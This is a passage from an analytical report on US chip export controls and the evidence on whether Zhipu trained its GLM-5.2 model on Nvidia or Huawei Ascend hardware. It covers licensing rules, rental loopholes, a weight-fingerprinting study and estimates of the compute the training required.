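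Because Zhipu is itself on the Entity List, Huawei needs a licence to sell it Ascend chips if those chips are subject to the EAR. This applies even when both companies and the chips are in China.

BIS threatens offenders with fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. These threats are weaker inside China, because US officials can't inspect a data centre or arrest its managers there, and because Huawei and Zhipu have already lost most of their access to American goods. The guidance does more to deter companies with business outside China, including banks, since the prohibition also covers financing.

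### Licensed sales of the H20 and H200

After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much slower arithmetic than the H100 but fast memory. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and said three months later that it would grant licences. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

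BIS eased its licensing policy for the H200 on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For customers in China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is also within these limits, so it became eligible in principle too. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres exceed both limits.

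The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. Its shipments to China, measured in TPP, must not exceed half of what it has shipped within the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

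One condition excludes Zhipu. The exporter must confirm that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to the chips. Without this confirmation, BIS goes back to the presumption of denial. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under such a licence therefore can't rent them to Zhipu, or even let Zhipu use a model that someone else trained on them. Buying H20s instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because Zhipu's listing requires a licence for any American chip, however slow.

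Few chips have been exported this way. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China was slow to let them in and issued its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries under these licences in August, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. GLM-5.2 had been out for two months by August, so licensed H200s in China can have played almost no part in its training.

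Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, which its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on an earnings call on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the company's chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security was changing its market. BIS's rule remains in force, but Nvidia isn't using it for now.

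### Renting chips before November 2026

A company that rents computing power sends data to a distant machine and gets results back. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR if no controlled software or technology changed hands. BIS (2014) returned to that opinion in answering a question about cloud programs that customers use without downloading them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley, says that US controls therefore did not bar a data centre from serving customers in countries to which it could not have shipped the chips.

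Officials gave these answers long before anyone rented thousands of accelerators to train a language model. As a result, a supplier needed a licence to send an H100 to Beijing, but a data centre in Malaysia could let a company in Beijing use one over the internet.

In a *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS warned that suppliers and cloud companies might need a licence if they knew that a model trained for a Chinese customer would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule. Zhipu's listing for aiding "military modernization" should have made cloud companies cautious, but it doesn't prove that they knew of either of these uses.

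General Prohibition 10 applies to Nvidia chips as well as Ascends, so a customer that knowingly uses smuggled H100s in a Chinese data centre breaks the rules even if it only rents them. If a data centre abroad ordered new chips specifically for Zhipu, BIS could have argued that Zhipu was the real recipient and that the supplier needed a licence.

### The limits of November 2026

On 28 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported new US restrictions on computing outside China that might delay Zhipu's next model. The article doesn't name a regulation, but the timing and scope match BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence"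 because of an executive order on terminology, but it covers the same kinds of chip as before.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies headquartered in several other countries under US arms embargoes. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

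Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked to work as one. Zhipu could perhaps stay below it by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected centres, which would suit inference much better than training.

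Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from getting more Nvidia chips. A rental that was running in November may therefore still be running lawfully in early December.

The rule also requires a licence for nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach unauthorised users. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier files reports. Tang (2026) adds in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies now have to identify their end users.

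Some of this may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". A bill that would write controls on remote access into law has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

### Five ways for Zhipu to get chips

The table shows what would have been legal for Zhipu under these rules in early 2026, around the releases of GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, and on 5 December 2026. Zhipu did not necessarily do any of it.

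| Route | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H100s | Seller needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Same |
| Buys H200s under licence | Closed to Zhipu: from January, BIS considered sales to other Chinese companies, but not to those on the Entity List | Same, and Nvidia has stopped shipping to China |
| Rents Nvidia chips from a Chinese cloud company | Generally legal if the chips entered China lawfully before the controls; illegal if Zhipu knew they were smuggled; barred for H200s sold under the January rule | Same limits, and the cloud company also needs a licence above 12 million TPP; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
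| Rents Nvidia chips abroad | Generally legal, unless the provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Provider needs a licence above 12 million TPP; existing services have until 17 February 2027; smaller rentals generally legal |
| Buys Ascend 910Bs or 910Cs | Presumed illegal by BIS, unless Huawei and its factory had licences; the sale to Zhipu needs one as well | Same |

For most of these routes, the legal duty falls first on the seller or the data centre. Zhipu would be at fault mainly if it knowingly used chips that someone had made, sold or smuggled in violation of the rules.

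In early 2026, renting abroad was the only way Zhipu could get large numbers of current Nvidia chips without obviously breaking US law. If Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 that way, it used a gap that BIS had left open since 2009. If it used smuggled H100s, the rules already forbade this and the US failed to enforce them. If it used 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, as the press reported, it did without Nvidia chips, but by BIS's reasoning this was one of the largest violations of US export rules on record.

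## What evidence is there that Zhipu trains on Nvidia chips?

There is good evidence that Zhipu has used Nvidia chips, but it doesn't establish which chips trained GLM-5.2. The most direct evidence is a trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights of one of Zhipu's GLM models. Zhipu's listing document implies that the company bought Nvidia chips until the summer of 2023, and an intelligence firm has since linked Zhipu to a Chinese cloud company that has them. Investigations of smuggling and of data centres abroad show how Zhipu could have got access to more, but they concern other buyers.

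### Tesari's research on Capital Online

The newest evidence is research by the intelligence firm Tesari. Kalaycı (2026) described it on 5 December for the Turkish news site Haber Aktüel, in *Çinli Yapay Zeka Firması, Nvidia Çipleri ile Modeller Eğitiyor* ("Chinese AI company trains models with Nvidia chips"). According to Kalaycı, Tesari found an extensive relationship between Zhipu and Capital Online, a Chinese cloud company. Cloud companies rent out their servers, so Zhipu could have trained a model there without owning any of the chips.

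Read literally, Kalaycı's Turkish describes Capital Online as a supplier of chips to Nvidia, but he probably meant that Nvidia supplies most of Capital Online's chips. He adds that Capital Online built a data centre with another Chinese computing company, AN-Link. He doesn't give the data centre's location or say that Zhipu uses it.

The article gives little support for its headline. Kalaycı doesn't explain what records Tesari relied on, which Nvidia chips Capital Online has, or when Zhipu used them. He doesn't mention GLM-5 or GLM-5.2, and he reports no reply from Zhipu or Capital Online. The only comment he includes from Nvidia is a general remark about complying with export controls that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made at a Senate hearing.

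Zhipu's "extensive relationship" with Capital Online could involve training, but Zhipu may rent the cloud company's servers only for inference. Or Capital Online may offer GLM models to its own customers, as cloud companies often do with open-weight models, in which case Zhipu would be the supplier. In February, writers turned a statement about inference on Chinese chips into a claim about training. Kalaycı's article doesn't contain enough detail to rule out the same mistake about Nvidia chips.

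Much of the article is about hacking. Kalaycı reports that the FBI has named a Zhipu model as one of several that work with a hacking tool called Artex, and that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters. These reports help explain why Washington is scrutinizing Zhipu, but they aren't evidence of which chips it trains on.

Tesari's research is still worth following up because it names a supplier, Capital Online, whose contracts, invoices or server logs could show what Zhipu rented and for what purpose. If Zhipu did train on Capital Online's chips, the legality would depend mostly on how and when Capital Online acquired them.

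### Zhipu's listing document

Zhipu published the prospectus required for its Hong Kong listing in December 2025, the month before its shares began trading. According to Kalaycı, Zhipu stated in the prospectus that since August 2023 it had not bought Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

This is better evidence than a press release because directors can be held liable for false statements in a listing document. But lawyers word such statements carefully, and this one is consistent with several lawful ways Zhipu could have used Nvidia chips.

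Zhipu could have used chips it already owned. If it has bought no such chips "since August 2023", it presumably bought some before then. These may have been H800s, which it could still buy legally that summer and could have kept for GLM-5 two years later. The number it had is unknown and may have been too small to pre-train a model of that size.

Zhipu could also have been renting Nvidia chips when it published the document and still have stated truthfully that it had bought none. So Tesari's findings don't contradict the document unless Capital Online sold Zhipu chips as well as computing time.

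The phrase "subject to US export controls" may leave a smaller gap, because Zhipu could buy the slower H20 freely until January 2025 and may not have counted it as a controlled chip. That depends on the exact wording, which a Turkish paraphrase doesn't reliably convey.

GLM-5 came out about two months after the document, so most of the model's pre-training probably took place in the period the statement covers. If the statement is accurate, Zhipu did not pre-train GLM-5 on a large new purchase of H100s or H200s. It could still have used old H800s, rented chips or Chinese ones, so the document is also compatible with the claim that it trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. If Zhipu had stopped buying Nvidia chips, it had good reason to try Huawei's, but this doesn't show that it trained its largest model on them.

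### The trace of Nvidia hardware in a GLM model

The research group Unemployment Labs found a way to tell from a model's published weights what kind of chip created them. Will DePue published the results on 12 November in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The group is a nonprofit led by DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, according to TechCrunch as cited in Owen (2026), *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

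Unemployment Labs drew attention for finding traces of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, in six models that four Chinese companies had released since April. Nobody has reported a US licence to export Blackwell chips to China. None of the six is a GLM model, and the newest GLM that the researchers could read matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H800.

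| Company | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |
| Zhipu | Newest GLM the researchers could read | None found |

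The sixth Blackwell model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, from November. The study's Hopper result for Zhipu counts against the claim that the company used only Ascend chips, since Nvidia makes Hopper. It may not point to an export control violation, because a Chinese company could own Hopper chips legally.

#### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training starts, software sets every weight to a pseudorandom number. These numbers look random, but a formula calculates them from a single number called the seed. The same seed on the same type of chip always gives the same starting weights.

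PyTorch, the software that Unemployment Labs examined, divides this job among parallel threads. Each thread generates its own sequence of numbers and places them in the weights at intervals equal to the total number of threads. A large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. The H800, the H200 and the standard data-centre version of the H100 each have 132 cores, and so use 270,336 threads. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296.

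Suppose a developer indexes both the weights in a large block and the threads from zero. On an H800, the first round of random numbers fills the weights up to 270,335, and the threads then start again from thread 0, so weight 300,000 gets the second number from thread 29,664. On a B200, the first round extends past weight 300,000, so that weight gets the first number from thread 300,000. With the same seed, both chips produce the same sequences but assign most of the numbers to different weights.

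Training then changes the weights, but it doesn't erase the pattern completely. Weights reserved for words that never appeared in the training data keep their starting values almost exactly. Most others only faintly resemble their starting values. Because a large model has billions of weights, software can detect even a faint resemblance if it has the starting values to compare them with.

#### How reliable the method is

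Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model. The researchers then tested that combination on weights they had kept out of the search, as Owen explains. This was needed because a search that large will always find something that fits by luck.

The researchers calculated that the best match from chance alone would be about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above the average for unrelated numbers. The strongest result for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

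The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed it. That is too few cases to show that the error rate is close to zero, since a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. The strength of the matches is a better reason to trust the results, although the published range of 49 to 1,385 sigma is for the Blackwell models, not GLM.

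The evidence would be weaker if the method also found Nvidia's pattern in models trained on other chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips. The researchers found no trace of Nvidia hardware in that model. This is only one case, but it is the closest to what Zhipu supposedly did.

The researchers identified one way to get a false Blackwell reading, which is to limit AMD's MI300X chip to 148 or 152 of its cores so that it reproduces the Blackwell layouts. To distinguish the two makers, they looked for values that AMD and Nvidia chips calculate slightly differently, and found 377 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but AMD is unlikely there because a company would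 have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

An operator could presumably also imitate Hopper by limiting an AMD chip to 132 cores. That would still not support the Ascend account, because Zhipu would then have started the model on another American company's chip.

#### What the reading says about GLM-5.2

The value of the Hopper reading as evidence depends on which GLM model it came from. In their main findings, the researchers describe the model only as the newest one they "could read", without giving a name or date. It could be a recent model, or an older one if the recent ones gave no clear signal.

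A reading from GLM-5, GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 would be strong evidence about GLM-5.2, because all three probably came from the same starting weights. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the trace. Kimi K3.1-Pro, for example, has the same seed as Kimi K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it may be K3 with more post-training. But a reading from a model older than GLM-5 would show only that Zhipu had once used Hopper chips, which its listing document already implies.

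Even a reading of GLM-5.2 would identify only the chips that created the starting weights. Zhipu could have created them on Nvidia hardware and then moved the model to an Ascend cluster for training. This seems unlikely, because developers normally create the starting weights on the same machines that train the model, and moving them to a different software stack would add work for no obvious benefit. Still, creating the starting weights takes a tiny part of the computation in a training run, and Unemployment Labs writes that a match supports the conclusion about training "without proving" it. TechCrunch dropped this distinction and reported that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips, according to Owen.

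The trace also can't show where later stages of training happened. If Zhipu started GLM-5 on H800s in 2025 and did all the extra training for GLM-5.2 on Ascend in the spring of 2026, the weights could still match Hopper. In that case, the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 "entirely" on Ascend would be false, but a more modest claim about Ascend's part in the later training could be true.

GLM-5's indexer might offer more evidence about those stages. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code match Hopper, but a small part matches Blackwell, so Moonshot seems to have added that part later, using newer machines. Zhipu also added GLM-5's indexer late. If Zhipu gave the indexer fresh starting values, they might show which chips the company was using at that point. GLM-5's weights are public, so anyone with the right skills could check.

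The Hopper interpretation is consistent with the GLM-5 report, which describes CUDA experiments during reinforcement learning. If the trace does come from GLM-5, two independent kinds of evidence suggest that Zhipu used Nvidia hardware both early and late in the model's training.

The Hopper match doesn't show that anyone broke US law, because the result would be the same whether Zhipu used H800s it bought legally in early 2023, H100s that someone later smuggled into China, or H200s it rented in Malaysia. The match is also consistent with the listing document, which allows for old chips and rented ones. Unemployment Labs doesn't list the H20 among the chips that share the Hopper fingerprint, so the match points to the faster Hopper chips.

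### Does Zhipu depend on chips abroad?

BIS began to restrict the rental of advanced chips outside China on 19 November, and reports of delays at Zhipu followed within days. EconoTimes reported that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, had been due in November but might not come out until 2027. If Zhipu trained its models entirely on Ascend chips in China, limits on foreign data centres should hardly affect their release. The delay suggests that Zhipu relied on rented chips abroad, most likely Nvidia's, for at least part of its work.

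The delay is weak evidence about how GLM-5.2 was trained, because there are other explanations for it. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) also attributes the delay to new protections against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The rule gave existing services until February, so it did not force any data centre to cut Zhipu off in November, though a nervous provider might have done so anyway or refused to rent out more chips. Zhipu may also have wanted the foreign chips to run its models for customers, or needed them for GLM-5.5 and not for earlier models.

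Zhipu is looking for more computing power. *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, by Liu and Osawa for The Information, reports that the company was considering its own chip as demand for its models soared. A company short of either Nvidia or Chinese chips might want its own, so this doesn't favour either account.

The main counter-evidence is the clusters of more than 10,000 chips each that Bloomberg's source described in July. TechNode (2026), in *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips*, counted them as "domestic computing capacity", which could mean that the chips were Chinese or only that the clusters were in China. If the clusters held Ascend chips and were running by the autumn of 2025, Zhipu could have used them to pre-train GLM-5. But TechNode doesn't date them, and it separates them from the new data centre, the only site it describes as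 using only Chinese chips.

### How Nvidia chips reach Chinese users

Zhipu would not be unusual if it had found a way to use Nvidia chips. In *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that is at least 750,000 chips.

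Training a large model takes a small fraction of that number. Unemployment Labs estimates that the training runs for the Blackwell models each needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Kimi K3 alone is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. But the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. Hopper chips are slower than Blackwell chips, so a company would need more of them, but still far fewer than China seems to have received.

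Some of Nvidia's chips go to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The best-known example is Megaspeed, which has offices in Singapore. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two more, both in California. Users in China might get access to the chips through these companies, but Chinese ownership doesn't prove that they have.

Nvidia chips also reach Chinese companies through foreign subsidiaries. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, its American subsidiary renamed itself Aivres and kept buying advanced Nvidia chips and exporting them through South-East Asia. According to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, some of the Chinese companies that benefited had military links, and US authorities have opened investigations.

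Servers also reach China after sales elsewhere that look legitimate. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and Chinese government filings later linked the servers to an AI company in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) notes that Bloomberg, which found the connection, did not report how the equipment was transferred. A model first trained on those servers would carry the same Hopper trace as one first trained on chips that a Chinese company had bought legally.

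Zhipu is on the Entity List, but that does not guarantee it is cut off from this trade. On the day the new BIS rule took effect, Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that, according to procurement records, blacklisted universities had obtained the chips.

Chinese companies can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, a figure Owen takes from TechCrunch. Zhipu could have rented a few thousand of these without attracting much notice, and until November the rental would generally have been legal. Of these investigations, however, only Tesari's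 is about Zhipu, and Kalaycı's account of it places the company's supplier in China.

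## How much computing did the model need, and could Ascend chips supply it?

Ascend chips could have supplied the computing that GLM-5.2 needed. Most of it probably went into pre-training GLM-5, the model GLM-5.2 builds on. That pre-training took roughly 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which about 10,000 Ascend 910Bs could have done in three months and 10,000 of Nvidia's H800s in a little over three weeks. These times assume that Zhipu kept the chips reasonably busy, which is harder on Ascend because the 910B has less memory and less mature software.

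### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter for every token. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Zhipu trained its base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives:

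6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If all 744 billion parameters had worked on every token, the total would have been almost 19 times as high.

The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. According to Zhipu's GLM-5 report, the company first trained on 27 trillion tokens with a context window of about 4,000 tokens, a length at which the comparisons are a small part of the work. It then extended the window, using 1 trillion tokens at 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. In the longest texts the comparisons can take more computation than everything the rule counts, but the three long-context stages made up only about 5% of the tokens. The comparisons probably add tens of per cent to the total.

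This estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning. The model uses about two FLOP per active parameter to generate each token of an attempt, then another six to learn from it. To match the computation of pre-training, Zhipu would have had to generate and learn from about 21 trillion tokens. It hasn't published the actual number. GLM-5.2 may have needed more computation per attempt than its predecessors, because Zhipu switched to a method with a critic, a second model that judges each attempt, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains. The cluster for this stage can be small, though. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an outside team's reinforcement learning run on GLM-5.2 with 64 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, half of them generating attempts and half updating the weights.

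How much extra long-context training GLM-5.2 received is unknown, but another trillion tokens would add only 3.5% by the six-FLOP rule, plus the computing needed for attention over very long texts. Allowing for all of this, 10^25 FLOP seems a plausible total for the training that ended up in GLM-5.2. That would make the times below about 50% longer.

Developers also have to pay for failed runs and experiments, which can cost far more than the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up only about 12% of Zhipu's spending on computing for research and development between mid-2024 and mid-2025. But Zhipu could have spread its experiments over whatever chips it had, so they don't determine how large a cluster it needed for the final model.

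### The chips compared

Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B chip, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ascend to Science*, list a peak of 294.9 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *AscendFHE* (2026) derives a figure of 295 for one version, the 910B3, from Huawei's CANN software. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* adopts an outside estimate of about 400, based on a teardown. The higher figure may describe a version with more working cores. If Zhipu had that version, it would have needed a quarter less time than the estimates below, which use 300.

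| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP per second) | 295 to 400 | 758 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Links to nearby chips (GB per second) | about 390 | about 400 per die | 400 | 900 |
| Native FP8 arithmetic | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The H100 in the table is the standard data-centre version. Nvidia also sells it as a plug-in card with a peak of 756. The memory and link speeds for the H800 come from *SMC-AI* (2026), which reports on the same simulations run on Nvidia and Huawei clusters. *SMC-AI* describes the links of the newer Ascend package as similar to the H800's.

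The 910C consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Some researchers count packages and others count dies, so comparisons between reports about 910C clusters can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, lists a "910C" as having 64 GB of memory, so the 128 in one of its training runs were probably 64 packages.

On paper, a 910B has about 30% of the H800's arithmetic speed and a 910C about 77%. The 910B has nearly half the H800's memory bandwidth, so its memory is fast relative to its arithmetic speed. To keep its processor busy, a program must perform about 184 operations for every byte it fetches from memory. For the H100 the figure is 295, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025). The 910B's memory is a particular weakness because of its small capacity, not its speed.

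### From operations to days

Chips don't sustain their peak speed throughout a training run, and the share of the peak that goes into useful work is called utilisation. At 30% utilisation, a 910B with a peak of 300 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second performs 90 teraFLOP per second of useful work, so pre-training GLM-5 would take about 21 million card-hours. An H800 at 35% utilisation performs 346 teraFLOP per second and would need about 5.5 million card-hours.

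| Chip | Utilisation | Card-hours | Days on 10,000 cards | Days on 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 10% | 63 million | 264 | 26 |
| Ascend 910B | 20% | 32 million | 132 | 13 |
| Ascend 910B | 30% | 21 million | 88 | 9 |
| Ascend 910B | 40% | 16 million | 66 | 7 |
| Ascend 910C | 30% | 8.4 million | 35 | 3 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15% | 13 million | 53 | 5 |
| Nvidia H800 | 35% | 5.5 million | 23 | 2 |

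Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800. A reasonable range for Ascend is 10% to 40%, since *SLAI T-Rex* reports an increase from 12% to 34% on the 910C after extensive tuning.

Training GLM-5 did not require the reported 100,000 chips. At 20% utilisation, about 15,000 910Bs would have finished in three months, and even at 10%, fewer than 30,000 would have been enough. Training would have taken 100,000 chips three months only if utilisation was below 3%. The figure isn't impossible, since a company with that many chips could have divided them among several models, experiments and paying customers, but the size of GLM-5 gives no reason to believe it.

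Zhipu's accounts make it less likely that the company had 100,000 cards. It reported spending about $216 million on outside computing services for research and development in the year to mid-2025. If it had rented 100,000 cards all year, that would come to about 25 cents per card-hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, and a 910B at the same price per operation would cost 45 to 90 cents. Zhipu's spending may have grown by the time it trained GLM-5, and the figure excludes hardware it owned. But Denain and Wu conclude from the company's disclosures that it relied mainly on outside computing services rather than a large cluster of its own.

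### Fitting the model into memory

A model takes up far more memory in training than when it answers requests. *AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what the software usually stores for each parameter: a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte gradient (the direction in which to change the parameter), a 4-byte precise copy and two 4-byte running averages for the optimiser. These total 18 bytes, but Zhipu used an optimiser called Muon, which needs only one running average, so 14 bytes is a better figure for GLM-5. For 744 billion parameters this is about 10.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 163 Ascend 910Bs or 131 H800s.

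A cluster of 10,000 cards has many times that much memory. But each card also needs room for activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps until it has worked out the adjustments. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which is similar in size to GLM-5, needed 199.5 GB per GPU without memory-saving methods and under 80 GB with them. That fits on an H800, which has 80 GB, but a 910B has only 64 GB.

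Developers can save more memory, but this usually slows training. They can discard activations and recalculate them later, which takes extra computation, or split the model over more cards, which creates more traffic between them. They can also move data to the server's ordinary memory. The *SLAI T-Rex* team did this with the optimiser's data, and timed the transfers so that one block moved while the chip worked on another. Its cards still used up to 54.6 GB of their 64 GB, so the team rejected a training schedule that would have overlapped more communication with computation but required each card to hold two pieces of the model.

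Zhipu used similar methods for GLM-5. It moved activations into ordinary memory, spread the gradients over many cards and processed the final layer's output in chunks. These methods would have helped on an 80 GB H800 as well as on a 64 GB Ascend, so they don't indicate which chips Zhipu used.

### Traffic between chips

*LongStraw* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has 75 mixture-of-experts layers, each of which routes every token to eight of 256 experts. The experts are on different chips, so in each layer the software has to send each token's data to the chosen experts and then collect the results. That makes 150 exchanges in the forward pass and another 150 in the backward pass. Chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data, so slow exchanges lower utilisation. Zhipu limited the number of layers in GLM-5 partly to reduce this traffic.

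*Mozart* (2026) cites an older measurement in which exchanges between experts took up to 40% of the running time. The share can be lower on Ascend chips. When the *SLAI T-Rex* team measured an early version of its training run, all communication together took 52% of the chips' time, but exchanges between experts took only 7.6%. Combining partial results and gradients took 25%, and passing data from one group of layers to the next took 19%, much of it spent waiting for chips that had fallen behind. The communication was partly due to limited memory, because a simple setup had to split each layer across four cards to fit, and those cards then had to keep combining their results.

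The team credited the low overhead of expert traffic to the fast network of Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a machine that links 384 chips. The press reports about Zhipu named the older 910B, which is usually installed in ordinary servers. Bai and colleagues at ByteDance trained on an unnamed accelerator that closely resembles the 910B. It has 64 GB of memory and performs just over 300 teraFLOP per second. Its links carried about 400 gigabytes per second inside a server but only 25 between servers.

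The ByteDance team reached 27% utilisation on 384 of these cards with a mixture-of-experts model of 100 billion parameters. An ordinary model of 36 billion parameters reached 46% on 256 cards but only 42% on 1,024. Utilisation also fell with longer texts, from 50% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. GLM-5 is more than seven times as large as that mixture-of-experts model and would have needed far more cards. For 910Bs in ordinary servers, 20% may be a more realistic guess than 30%, and at 20% training would have taken more than four months on 10,000 cards.

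### Failures during long runs

A failure can stop the whole training run until the operators find the fault, replace the card or server, reconnect the other cards and reload the last saved copy of the model. Any training done since that copy was saved is lost.

*FFTrainer* (2025) gives a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of breaking down within three hours from GPU failures alone. Rebuilding the connections can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, and longer with more. If a cluster broke down every three hours and lost half an hour each time, a utilisation of 30% would effectively be 25%.

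Even if Ascend cards were as reliable as Nvidia's, training the same model on the 910B would on average involve nearly four times as many card failures as on the H800, because it needs nearly four times as many card-hours at the utilisation rates assumed above. A cluster of 100,000 cards would finish sooner but break down much more often while it ran.

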